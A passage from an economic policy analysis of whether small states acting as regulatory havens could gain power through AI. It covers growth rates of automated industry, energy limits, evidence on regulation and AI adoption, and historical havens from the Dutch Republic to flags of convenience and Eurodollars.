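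Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that faster technological progress wouldn't make secrets leak faster, because people and institutions would still work at their usual speed. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its first bomb. In the comments he added that if AI made progress 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months to take a new product apart and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. At that speed, a six-month lead would equal about 50 years of ordinary progress in military technology. Spying would also become harder once AI systems did the research and no human knew the secrets.

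Davidson replied that copying should speed up as much as inventing, since AI would help with both and a copier can learn from the finished product. He also thought that more technology spreads through sales and publications than through spies. It turned out that Kokotajlo had assumed other countries had no comparable AI, while Davidson had assumed they were perhaps six months behind or could buy access to the leader's models.

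Davidson then partly conceded the point. He thought that during a very rapid burst of progress in AI software, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. German companies using older AI might then be too slow to copy American products. But he expected the burst to end, because progress in software must eventually slow near computational and physical limits, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also argues. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and if it still took years to multiply the number of factories, they would have time to catch up.

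Kokotajlo expected factories to multiply so fast that the leader would control more than half of the useful world economy before anyone caught up. Davidson agreed that a country could outgrow the world if it managed this within about six months, but he was less confident that factories could multiply so quickly. He also pointed out that the leader would need the help of companies such as ASML and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up.

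To match the rest of the world's machines and buildings, a small state would have to grow even faster than a large one. If Singapore's share of them is about the same as its share of world output, it would need about 200 times as many as it has now. To get there in six months, it would have to double its stock every 24 days.

Kokotajlo's own example shows another problem. He imagined that Israel was six months ahead in AI with 5% of the world's compute, while the United States had more than ten times as much. He conceded that this didn't work, because the United States' extra compute would let it catch up quickly, but he continued the example by supposing that the Americans needed six more months. Even 5% is a lot for a small state. By Segal's figures, all countries other than the United States and China had only about 10% between them in May 2025.

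Davidson also asked whether Kokotajlo was assuming that the Israeli government and the AI company had effectively merged. Otherwise, the company would do most of its business with foreign firms and might outgrow the rest of the world without Israel doing the same.

Kokotajlo's small nation also differs from a regulatory haven in that it has better AI than anyone else. A haven would allow uses of AI that other countries forbid, probably with models that foreign companies had developed and could sell elsewhere. Once a rival relaxed its rules, its companies could immediately use the same models. The haven's remaining advantage would be the factories and power stations it had already built and what it had learned by running them.

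### How fast could machines multiply?

Davidson and Hadshar divide the growth of an automated economy into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through their phone cameras and advising them as they work. They think this could raise physical output about tenfold. They expect workers to become twice as productive and firms to become three times as productive through better organisation. The number of manual workers could also double as people leave office jobs that AI has taken over. A small state could get the same tenfold increase as a large one, but the absolute gain would depend on how many workers it had.

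In the second stage, robots do the manual work too, and factories can produce everything needed to build more factories. Davidson and Hadshar put the first doubling of the robot population at about a year, though elsewhere in the same paper they suggest a few years. They reached the shorter figure in two ways:

- American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half the value of their buildings and equipment. If all of that output went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI could shorten this to a year or less.
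- A humanoid robot costs around $100,000. If it worked day and night as well as a very productive person, it could do $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to about a year, mainly because the robots would also have to build new factories.

The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but the stocks of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two years when demand was high.

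In the third stage, microscopic machines build things atom by atom. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones, so Davidson and Hadshar use animals to get a rough idea of how fast such industry could grow at most. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks. A small state trying to match the rest of the world in six months would therefore need its industry to double faster than a rat population can, from the beginning.

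If the small state's economy first doubles in one year, and its growth rate doubles after every three doublings, it would grow 200-fold in roughly four years. It would need less growth if it only wanted to match the United States, but its larger rivals would still have to do very little for a few years.

### Land and sunlight

An economy run by machines needs a lot of energy, and a small country has little land to collect it on. The table gives a rough estimate of how much solar power Singapore and the UAE could produce at home. The estimate is an original calculation from approximate figures for land, sunlight and electricity use. It assumes that solar panels cover the whole of each country and turn 20% of the sunlight into electricity.

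| | Singapore | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | 740 km² | 84,000 km² |
| Average sunlight, day and night | 190 watts per m² | 250 watts per m² |
| Maximum solar power | 28 gigawatts | 4,200 gigawatts |
| Average electricity use now | 6.5 gigawatts | 19 gigawatts |
| Needed for 13% of American GDP | 45 gigawatts | 130 gigawatts |
| Needed to match American GDP | 350 gigawatts | 1,000 gigawatts |

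The last two rows assume that each country keeps using as much electricity per dollar of output as it does now. On that assumption, Singapore could not reach 13% of American output, the lowest threshold for geopolitical power considered earlier, using only its own solar power. The UAE could match the American economy by covering a quarter of its land with solar panels. Its maximum solar output is somewhat more than the electricity the world generates today.

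More efficient machines would ease the energy limit. Davidson and Hadshar consider robots that use 100 watts each, about as much as a human body. Singapore's 28 gigawatts could run 280 million of them, more than the number of workers in the United States. Singapore could also build nuclear reactors or import more energy, although imports would leave it dependent on its suppliers. In either case, nearly all the electricity it used would end up as heat. At 350 gigawatts, Singapore would release two and a half times as much heat as it receives from sunlight. The wind and sea would carry some of that away, but the city would probably become very unpleasant to live in.

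These limits are much further away for the world as a whole. Trammell and Korinek note that humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface. Singapore's electricity use alone equals about a twentieth of the sunlight that falls on its land.

Trammell and Korinek also model a fully automated economy with a fixed amount of land. Land prevents growth from accelerating for ever, but the economy can still grow quickly. Its long-run growth rate is the rate of technological progress divided by land's share of income. If that share is 5% and technology improves by 1% a year, output grows by 20% a year.

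In this model, land has the role that labour has in ordinary growth theory. Two countries with the same technology and savings rate eventually produce in proportion to their land. The United States has about 110 times as much land as the UAE and over 12,000 times as much as Singapore. The model leaves out imported energy, and with a land share as low as 5%, land could take many decades to have this effect. A small state that started early might therefore stay ahead for a long time, but automation would gradually replace the disadvantage of a small population with that of a small territory.

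Space could offer a way around this. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, and Davidson thinks a country could use a temporary lead to claim much of the rest and so make its lead permanent. He leaves open whether the leader could claim a larger share of that energy than its share of world output. If it couldn't, a small state would have to become a large part of the world economy before it went into space.

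### Catching up

A small state that doesn't lead can still grow quickly by adopting what others have invented, which economists call catch-up growth. How much it can gain depends on how far behind it is. Singapore already produces more per head than the United States, so it has little room to catch up. Reaching the American level would raise output 2.6-fold in Estonia and 1.7-fold in the UAE. However, a country's population limits the total output it can reach by catching up. Estonia has 0.4% as many people as the United States, so at the American level of output per head it would produce about 0.4% as much.

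Automation would remove this ceiling, because a follower could copy the machines and would no longer need the people. But copying would take time, and the same delay would leave the follower with a smaller share of the leader's output as growth sped up. Suppose a follower is two years behind the leader on the same path. If output doubles every year, the follower has a quarter of the leader's output. If it doubles every two months, the follower has less than a four-thousandth. It could catch up only after the leader's growth had slowed.

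Good regulation could shorten the delay, and history suggests that this can matter more than inventing the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's view that great powers gained on their rivals in past technological revolutions by building institutions that spread new technology throughout the economy, and that the first country to develop a technology wasn't necessarily the one that benefited most. But those great powers had large economies through which to spread the technology. A small state that was equally good at spreading technology would become richer and stay closer to the leader. To move ahead, it would have to develop new technology itself, and larger countries have more researchers and more compute for that.

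## Do better rules make countries grow faster or adopt more AI?

If good regulation helps countries use new technology, well-regulated countries should have grown faster in the past and should be using more AI now. They are richer, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to their rules.

Part of the link may be reverse causation. A rich country can afford well-paid officials and quick courts, so wealth may produce good regulation. Something else may also cause both (an omitted variable). An educated population, for instance, might supply both productive workers and competent regulators.

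### Institutions and income

Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson tried to solve both problems in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), part of the work for which they later shared a Nobel prize. They needed an "instrument", something that had shaped countries' institutions but had no other effect on income today, and chose the death rates of European soldiers, sailors and bishops in the colonies. Europeans settled where they could survive, and set up institutions that protected their own property. In colonies where malaria and yellow fever killed them, they set up regimes to extract what they could. The paper argued that these institutions outlived colonial rule.

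They measured institutions by a score from 0 to 10 for how safe private investment was from government seizure between 1985 and 1995. Across 64 former colonies, twice the settler mortality went with a score about 0.42 points lower and income per head about a third lower. If mortality affects income only through institutions, dividing one effect by the other gives the effect of a single point:

(change in log income) ÷ (change in score) = −0.397 ÷ −0.423 ≈ 0.94.

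An extra point on the scale multiplies income per head by about 2.6 (e^0.94). Comparing the same countries without the instrument gives a factor of 1.7.

The result depends on settlers having affected later income only through the institutions they built. In *Do Institutions Cause Growth?*, Glaeser, La Porta and colleagues (2004) pointed out that settlers also brought their education. When they tested schooling alongside institutions, schooling predicted income and institutions didn't. They also objected to the score used to measure institutions, because a dictator who respects property rights can score as well as a government restrained by a constitution. In their view, many poor countries first grew under dictators who chose good policies, and improved their political institutions afterwards.

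In *Institutions, Human Capital and Development* (2014), Acemoglu, Robinson and Francisco Gallego revisited the argument, using the presence of Protestant missionaries in the early twentieth century as a separate instrument for schooling. They found that institutions still mattered, while the effect of schooling shrank to roughly what studies of individual wages find. David Albouy also challenged the mortality data, showing in 2012 that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from other countries.

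Most economists would probably accept that secure property rights help growth over the long run, but that doesn't show that a good AI law would help in the next ten years. The colonial evidence concerns differences that built up over centuries, and Singapore is the only one of the three small states in the sample.

### What business regulation adds to growth

*Regulation and Growth* (Djankov, McLiesh and Ramalho, 2006) looks more directly at the rules companies deal with. It combines the World Bank's Doing Business measures for 135 countries, which cover areas such as starting a firm, registering property and enforcing a contract. Moving from the worst quarter of countries to the best was associated with 2.3 percentage points more annual growth.

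That effect is large, but Djankov and his co-authors measured growth from 1993 to 2002 and the regulations mostly at the end of that period or later, so fast growth might have funded better rules. Haidar (2012), in *The Impact of Business Regulatory Reforms on Economic Growth*, followed 172 countries over five years and found that each reform was associated with about 0.15 percentage points more growth. A government would need about fifteen average-sized reforms to gain the 2.3 points, if the effects added up.

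Even the full 2.3 points wouldn't change the balance of power quickly. A state with a fiftieth of its rival's output, growing at 5.3% while the rival grew at 3%, would need 86 years to reach 13% of the rival's output and about 180 to overtake it. That gain also comes from escaping the worst quarter of countries. Singapore is already near the top of every ranking of this kind, so it has little left to gain from improving ordinary business rules. A further advantage would have to come from permitting things that other well-run countries forbid, an effect that Djankov and his co-authors didn't measure.

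### Does being small slow a country down?

Easterly and Kraay (2000), in *Small States, Small Problems?*, compared countries with fewer than a million people with all the others. Small states were richer than other countries in the same region, mainly because they were more productive, but they grew at the same rate. Their growth varied more from year to year because they trade more and changes in the prices of their imports and exports hit them harder. Easterly and Kraay judged that openness to trade still added more to growth than this instability took away.

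Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore explain in *The Size of Nations* (2003) why small countries can do so well. Being large has two main economic benefits. Some government services cost about the same however many people they serve, so a $3 billion defence project costs $600 per head in a country of 5 million and $10 in a country of 300 million. A large country also gives its companies a large home market. But a large population disagrees more about what the government should do. Free trade also makes a large home market much less of an advantage, because a company in a small country can sell to the whole world. Alesina, Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg tested this idea in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (2000) and found that a large population helped growth less in countries that were more open to trade.

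Being small is no great handicap for a state that can trade freely, but it doesn't drive growth either. The well-known small successes can mislead, because for every Singapore there are several islands of similar age that get little attention. Alesina and Spolaore's argument also implies that a small state's prosperity depends on other countries' willingness to keep trading with it.

### Data protection and start-ups

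Studies of particular technology laws have a cleaner design than comparisons of whole countries, because a law starts on a known date. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what companies may do with personal data, took effect in May 2018. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares the change in European start-up funding with the change in American funding over the same months, a method called difference-in-differences. Relative to the United States, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6%.

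A comparison like this can exaggerate the damage. If an investor moves a million dollars from Berlin to Boston, the gap between the two grows by two million, even though Berlin lost only one million. But a regulatory haven's policy aims to attract diverted money, and the study is some of the best evidence that investors respond to strict technology rules within months.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. After GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps disappeared and the number of new apps fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users. The loss of new apps matters more, because nobody can tell in advance which app will succeed. The paper estimated that this loss would, in the long run, cut consumers' benefit from apps by about a third. It didn't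 put a value on the privacy that users gained.

Neither result implies that a company could have escaped the GDPR by moving, because the law covers any company that offers services to people in the EU, wherever its office is. *The GDPR Effect* (Frey and Presidente, 2022) compares companies around the world by how much they sold to Europe, and estimates that exposure to the law cut profits by 8% and sales by 2%. A small state outside the EU can free its companies from such a law only when they serve customers at home or in other permissive countries, and Estonia can't do even that because it is an EU member.

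### Do sandboxes help?

A regulatory sandbox lets selected companies try out a product on real customers under relaxed rules while the regulator watches. Britain's financial regulator opened the best-known one in 2016 and admitted companies in batches. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) used the batches to compare companies that had already entered with similar ones that hadn't. Entry increased the capital a company raised over the next two years by about 15%, and its chance of raising any by about half.

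The regulator chose which companies to admit and may have picked ones that investors would have liked anyway. Comparing early entrants with later ones only partly corrects for this. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the looser rules. Investors know little about a young company, and admission to the sandbox shows them that a regulator has examined it. If that is the main benefit, sandboxes work more through good supervision than through looser rules, and a country that simply abolished the rules would lose the effect. A regulator that admitted everybody might also lose some of it.

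### Who uses AI most?

The UAE and Singapore lead the world by a wide margin in the most widely quoted measure of AI use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 in each country who used a generative AI product during the period. The table adds second-quarter figures from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) and, for South Korea and the United States, from the Chinese news site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

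| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

Excellent digital government evidently doesn't guarantee that people will use AI. Estonia wasn't among the top 25 countries for AI use in the first quarter, so the share of people using AI there was no higher than Italy's 30.2%. Denmark, which the United Nations ranked first for digital government in 2024, was 22nd, with 31.2%.

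Strict rules don't seem to prevent AI adoption either. Nine countries that apply the GDPR ranked above the United States in the first quarter, led by Norway, Ireland and France, all close to 50%. South Korea gained more than any other country in the top 25 that quarter, and its general AI law took effect that January, though with a grace period before any fines. Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than its predecessors, AI use in South Korea rose by about five points in half a year.

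None of this settles whether permissive rules matter, because the measure counts someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email as a user, and almost every country allows that. The small-state argument is about hospitals, driverless taxis and automated factories, where the law can stop a project altogether. Few companies in Europe make much use of AI even where it is legal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, in which 7% said they used AI significantly.

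The adoption figures are also less precise than their decimal places make them look. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft starts with anonymous usage data from its own platforms and scales it up to account for phones and other devices. Countries with too little data get a regional average, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026). The method may be less reliable for the UAE, because millions of its residents are migrant labourers and domestic workers who have a phone but probably no computer. The UAE estimate therefore depends heavily on how Microsoft adjusts for phones.

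Anthropic separately measures how much each country uses its Claude models relative to its working-age population. It reported that Israel and Singapore were among the early leaders. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australia had moved into first place by July 2026, with more than six times the use expected for its population. Singapore does well on both Anthropic's and Microsoft's measures, so its high position is unlikely to be due only to Microsoft's method.

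### Income, schools and city life

Rich countries use more AI. Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head tends to have 0.7% more Claude use per head. Borrowing that figure for Microsoft's measure, and taking the United States as the starting point, gives a rough prediction from income alone:

predicted share = 33% × (GDP per head ÷ American GDP per head)^0.7.

At market exchange rates, the formula predicts 34% for Singapore and 22% for the UAE. Adjusted for local prices, GDP per head is about $157,000 in Singapore and $82,000 in the UAE, and the predictions rise to 49% and 31%. So income could explain about half of Singapore's lead over the United States, but none of the UAE's. The prediction is unreliable for a single country. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) uses Anthropic's own data to show that the link with income does not hold among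 middle-income countries.

City life probably explains some of the rest. Within the United States, Anthropic (2026) found more Claude use in states with more computing and mathematical workers, who tend to live in and around cities. Suppose a third of a large country's working-age people lived in big cities, and half of them used AI, compared with a quarter of those elsewhere. The national figure would be 33%, the same as America's, but a state consisting of one such city would score 50% without doing anything differently. It would be fairer to compare Singapore with London or Boston than with Britain or the United States, but Microsoft's ranking covers only whole economies.

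Education is a weaker explanation. In the OECD's 2022 tests of 15-year-olds, Singapore came first in mathematics and Estonia had the best result in Europe, while the UAE scored below the average for rich countries. But the UAE's scores are a poor guide to the skills of its workforce, because nearly nine in ten residents are foreigners and most of them went to school elsewhere. English may matter more, since it is an official language in Singapore and the usual language of business in Dubai.

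The rest may be the effect of policy. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) credits the leading countries' early investment in digital infrastructure, training and government use of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations article takes the UAE and Singapore as evidence that the attitude and resources of governments and companies make a big difference. That is plausible, but both explanations are based on what the top countries have in common. Denmark and Estonia also invested early in digital infrastructure, but they use less than half as much AI as the UAE. Microsoft also has some interest in praising the UAE's policies, because it has invested in G42, the country's leading AI company. In any case, investing in infrastructure and training is a different policy from allowing what other countries forbid.

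### Preparedness and the value of AI

*Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024) introduced the AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The index combines digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics into a score from 0 to 1. Singapore came first in 2023 with 0.80, while the United States scored 0.77, Estonia 0.76 and the UAE about 0.63. The index put Estonia well ahead of the UAE, but Microsoft's data on actual use now show the reverse.

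The regulation part of the index has been a better predictor. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) found that regulatory readiness was the strongest predictor, of the national characteristics they tested, of how much a country gained from AI relative to its GDP. They used samples of a million Claude conversations to estimate how much working time AI saves, matching each conversation to an occupational task and multiplying the hours saved by local wages for that kind of work. Modifying software with Claude saved 3.2 hours, while answering a customer's question saved about 17 minutes. Across 86 countries, they estimated that the time saved was worth $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. The estimate ranged from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion depending on how they scaled up from Claude to all AI.

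This is the most direct support so far for the idea that regulation helps a country benefit from AI, but it supports regulatory quality, not permissiveness. The IMF's regulatory score measures how well a country's laws adapt to digital business and how effective its government is, so a country gets no points for having no rules. Fan and Nguyen left out the other three parts of the index because these rise and fall too closely with income to test separately, which creates an omitted-variable problem. Countries with adaptable laws usually also have fast internet and skilled workers, so the regulatory score may also reflect the effects of those advantages.

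The gain is modest compared with the economic gap between small and large states. If a small state saved twice as much time as its rivals and turned all the saved time into output, it would gain about 3.4% of GDP relative to them. That would reduce a 50-fold gap in GDP to 48-fold.

The IMF's growth simulations are consistent with the claim but can't test it. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025) models the world economy, with each country's gain depending on how much of its work AI can affect, how prepared it is, and whether it can get the technology. In the simulations, growth rises more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income ones. But the model assumes that being prepared increases the gain, so the simulations can only estimate how large that benefit would be if the assumption is right.

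### From readiness to influence

The remaining question is whether being good at AI gives a state power over other states. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?* (Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, July 2026) looked for signs that it does, using the 2023 Government AI Readiness Index, which scores 193 governments from 0 to 100. The United States scored 84.8, Singapore 82.0 and China about 70. Since China is far more powerful than Singapore, the index clearly measures something other than power.

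Countries with high readiness scored much better on the United Nations' index of digital government, and tended to be politically stable and to have more embassies abroad. The first link means little, because the two indices share some components. Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues therefore also checked whether countries improved after becoming more ready. They followed about 177 countries between 2019 and 2023, comparing each with its own past, and found effects close to zero.

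They also ran an event study of national AI strategies. Governments adopted their first strategies in different years, so the study could compare each adopter with countries that had none, for up to three years before and after adoption. If strategies worked, adopters should have started to outperform the others afterward. The effects were small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

This is only weak evidence that AI policy is useless. Many governments publish a strategy and then do little, and three years is a short time to see results. The main outcome was the digital government index, which the United Nations updates only every two years. It measures online services at home, so a country could gain a good deal of influence abroad without its score changing. But the evidence that readiness already brings influence is only correlational.

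Sadegh-Zadeh and colleagues suggest three ways a country might later gain influence: other states may copy its rules, international bodies may rely on its experts, or it may bring together a coalition of like-minded governments. The fifteen founders of the Global Partnership on AI, an international forum, nearly all came from the countries with high readiness. All three routes require other governments to trust the small state's judgement about AI. A reputation for careful regulation would help it earn that trust, and a reputation for allowing whatever others forbid would probably make that harder.

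## What did earlier regulatory havens gain?

For at least four centuries, small states have used their laws to attract business or build industry. Their history bears mainly on the last three premises of the small-state argument: that the host keeps much of the gain, that wealth becomes power, and that larger rivals fail to respond in time.

### The Dutch Republic

In 1600 the Dutch Republic had about 1.5 million people, compared with 4.2 million in Britain and 18.5 million in France. Broadberry (2021), in *Accounting for the Great Divergence*, estimates that the Dutch produced about 70% more per head than the British, so their total output was 61% of Britain's. The two countries were level on Beckley's measure. The Dutch economy was perhaps a sixth the size of France's. So the Republic was a small state, but much less so than Singapore is today, since the United States has 56 times Singapore's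 population.

The Dutch turned wealth into power mainly by taxing it. The table shows annual state revenue per person in grams of silver, using figures Broadberry compiled.

| | Dutch Republic | England | France | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1609 | 76 | 15 | 18 | 63 |
| 1650–1659 | 114 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| 1700–1709 | 211 | 92 | 44 | 29 |
| 1780–1789 | 228 | 172 | 78 | 59 |

In the first decade of the seventeenth century, the Republic raised nearly twice as much in total as England. It raised about a third as much as France, with a twelfth of France's population.

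This took very capable administration. Gelderblom's *The Political Economy of the Dutch Republic* describes how town magistrates held regular baking trials from 1596 to measure how much grain went into a loaf, so that they could tax all of it. Their taxes probably made Dutch rye bread 25% more expensive than similar bread elsewhere in Europe. Holland, the richest province, increased its revenue tenfold between 1580 and 1650. Because it could reliably pay interest, it could also borrow cheaply from its own merchants and officials. In return for their taxes, people got naval protection, flexible courts, drained land and poor relief.

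The Dutch paid the highest taxes in Europe, whereas modern havens usually offer low ones. But merchants paid much lower customs duties in Amsterdam than in London, and the Dutch Republic tolerated people and books that other governments persecuted or banned. After Spain captured Antwerp in 1585, scores of merchants and mostly Calvinist craftsmen moved north, according to Harreld's *The Dutch Economy in the Golden Age*. Refugee weavers helped Leiden more than double its cloth production by the 1660s, and Amsterdam went from about three sugar refineries to fifty. In the late seventeenth century, the Dutch printed nearly four times as many books per head as Western Europe as a whole. Galileo, whom the Inquisition had forbidden to publish, had his last major book printed in Leiden.

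The refugees settled in the Republic, invested there and paid its taxes, so most of the income they produced stayed in the country.

It is hard to say how much of this success the Republic's own rules explain. *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) found that income per head in Holland rose by 70% between 1505 and 1595, and most of that growth came before independence. *How to be Dutch the modern way* (Prak, 2015) shows the Dutch ahead of England long before Antwerp fell. Holland had set up its system of public borrowing under Habsburg rule in the 1540s, and its property laws were older. After 1600, income per head rose by only 8% in two centuries. The Republic became a great power just as growth in income per head was ending, largely because it could mobilise the wealth it already had.

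Larger countries responded by copying the Dutch and attacking them. England modelled its public finances on Holland's, and France founded its own East India company. From 1651 the English Navigation Acts shut Dutch ships out of much of England's trade, while France imposed high tariffs. England fought three wars against the Dutch between 1652 and 1674, and France invaded in 1672.

The Dutch survived all this, but they could not keep up with the cost. In the eighteenth century England could raise up to four times as much tax as the Republic, and France could tax a population 20 to 25 times that of Holland. By the end of the War of the Spanish Succession, interest payments took up more than 60% of Holland's revenue. In 1715, after the Republic had been a great power for about a century, its central government stopped paying interest on its own debt for nine months.

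Holland stayed rich for much longer. In the 1760s its government still borrowed at lower interest rates than any other in Europe, and at the end of the century only the English produced more per person. But French troops still occupied the country in 1795.

### Britain

Britain began the eighteenth century as a middling power and gained power partly because it stopped being a small country. In 1700 Britain and Ireland together had 8.6 million people, compared with France's 21.5 million, and their combined economy was a little over half the size of France's. By 1820 it was slightly larger than France's, partly because their population had more than doubled while France's had grown by less than half.

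Many economists trace its rise to the Glorious Revolution of 1688–89, after which Parliament controlled public spending and the Crown could no longer easily seize property or default on its debts. Gelderblom doubts that the change was so sudden, because returns on land and capital show no break around 1690.

British output grew by 1.08% a year between the 1690s and the 1830s. Broadberry divides this growth into its immediate sources, with more labour, education, capital and farmland contributing 0.92 percentage points and greater efficiency the other 0.16. Some of the extra labour came from a longer working year, which rose in England from under 150 days in the early sixteenth century to more than 300 by the early nineteenth, partly because the Reformation had abolished many religious holidays.

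These figures don't show why people worked, studied and invested more. Broadberry gives some credit to institutions, because the state was strong enough to protect property and Parliament could restrain the state. But he also stresses coal, the growth of London and Britain's position on the Atlantic, and considers his conclusions about causes tentative. Nobody has reliably estimated how much institutions contributed.

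His data do suggest how good institutions may have helped. Britain and the Netherlands pulled ahead of the rest of Europe because their periods of decline were fewer and milder, not because they grew faster in good years. A stable, competent government could plausibly have that effect, but this is a much slower way to get ahead than the one Shulman imagines for a haven.

Other countries also caught up slowly. Fouquet and Broadberry compare average income per head in a group of European countries with that of the richest of them. The average was 42% of the leader's in 1600, when Holland led, and recovered to 61% by 1700. It fell to 41% by 1900, when Britain led, and reached 84% in 2000. The richest country tended to keep its place for a century or more.

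Britain's lead in total output was shorter-lived. The American economy was about the same size as the British one in 1870 and 2.3 times as large by 1913, although Americans then produced only 8% more per head. Once a much larger country has learned the same techniques, it can produce more in total without producing more per head.

### Industry without patents

Britain has granted patents to inventors since the early seventeenth century, but historians still disagree about whether this encouraged invention, as MacLeod and Nuvolari report in *Patents and Industrialization*. Two small countries industrialised without patents. The Netherlands abolished them in 1869 and restored them in 1912. Switzerland had none for most of the period from 1850 to 1907, and its 1888 law covered only inventions that could be shown in a physical model, which excluded chemical processes.

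This is a much clearer case of permissiveness than the Dutch Golden Age, because local companies could legally copy foreign inventions without paying. Dutch firms made margarine, which a French chemist had invented, and Philips began making light bulbs in 1891 without a licence from Edison. Manufacturers in Basel copied dyes from the German and French chemical industries across the border.

In *Industrialization without national patents*, the economist Eric Schiff found that both countries did well and became centres for certain industries, according to Techdirt's *Discussions On The Abolition Of Patents In The UK, France, Germany* (2013). The companies' owners were mostly local, so the profits stayed at home. Some of these companies long outlived the policy. Philips still exists, and the drug company Novartis descends from Basel dye makers.

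The effect on the whole economy is much harder to see. Between 1870 and 1913, income per head grew by about 1.7% a year in Switzerland and 1.6% in Germany, which had a strong patent law from 1877. In the Netherlands it grew by 0.9%, slightly less than in Britain or Belgium. Copying evidently helped particular industries, but Switzerland and the Netherlands grew little faster than their neighbours, if at all.

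Switzerland had an especially good arrangement for a while. It belonged to the Paris Union, an international patent agreement, so Swiss inventors could get protection abroad while Swiss manufacturers copied foreign inventions at home. According to *The Economics of the International Patent System*, the German government ended this by threatening economic sanctions on behalf of its chemical companies, and Switzerland extended its patent law in 1907. In the Netherlands, the debate over restoring patents was partly about whether imitation was unethical and damaged national pride.

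Both countries gave up the policy after about forty years, by which time they had established industries that could manage without it. But neither country gained visible influence over its neighbours, and Switzerland's neighbours influenced Switzerland instead.

### Ships under another flag

Every merchant ship must be registered in a country, and that country's law applies on board. Most governments once registered only ships owned by their own citizens. Panama opened its register to foreign owners in the early twentieth century, and Liberia followed in 1948. Owners who register there pay modest fees, avoid tax on shipping profits and can hire crew from anywhere. Critics call these registers "flags of convenience".

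The policy has succeeded by its own standard. At the start of 2026, ships registered in Liberia could carry 447 million tons and those in Panama 350 million, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime and other transport* (2026). Liberia had about 18% of the world's capacity. The largest owners were in Greece, China and Japan. Greek owners controlled 5,124 ships in January 2025, but only 562 flew the Greek flag (ot.gr, 2025).

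Very little of the shipping business moved with the registration. The ships rarely visit Liberia, the crews are seldom Liberian, and an American company runs the register from Virginia. Liberia receives fees, but the freight earnings go to the owners. Liberia remains one of the world's poorest countries, with a GDP of less than $1,000 per head. Panama is far richer, but it also has a canal and a large banking and trading sector.

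Liberia has gained some influence within shipping. It has a seat among the leading maritime states on the Council of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that sets shipping rules, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Widens Competitive Edge in Global Maritime Space*. That is a real gain for a country of under six million people with hardly any ships of its own, but it hasn't given Liberia any obvious weight in other matters.

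Larger states have mostly accepted open registers, which serve their own shipowners. Norway, Denmark and Germany created second registers with looser crewing rules in the late 1980s to win ships back. But governments inspect foreign ships in their ports and publish lists of flags with good safety records. Liberia is on the top list in both Europe and Asia, according to Lloyd's List. Panama has had to remove tankers from the "shadow fleet", which carries oil in defiance of sanctions. Shipowners want a permissive flag, but they also need one that foreign ports will trust, so even this business depends partly on regulatory quality.

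### Dollars in London

In the 1950s an American rule called Regulation Q limited the interest that banks could pay on deposits. It didn't apply to dollars deposited abroad, which became known as Eurodollars. The market for them grew up in London, and Britain's Midland Bank was a pioneer.

In 1955 Midland wanted pounds to lend at home, where credit was scarce. St. Louis Fed (2022) explains how it got them:

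1. Midland offered 1.875% on thirty-day dollar deposits, more than American banks could legally pay.
2. It sold the dollars for pounds.
3. At the same time, it agreed to buy the dollars back later at a fixed price, which cost it another 2.125% at an annual rate.

The pounds therefore cost Midland 1.875 + 2.125 = 4% a year, when the Bank of England's lending rate was 4.5%. Depositors earned more than they could in New York, and Midland borrowed more cheaply than it could in London.

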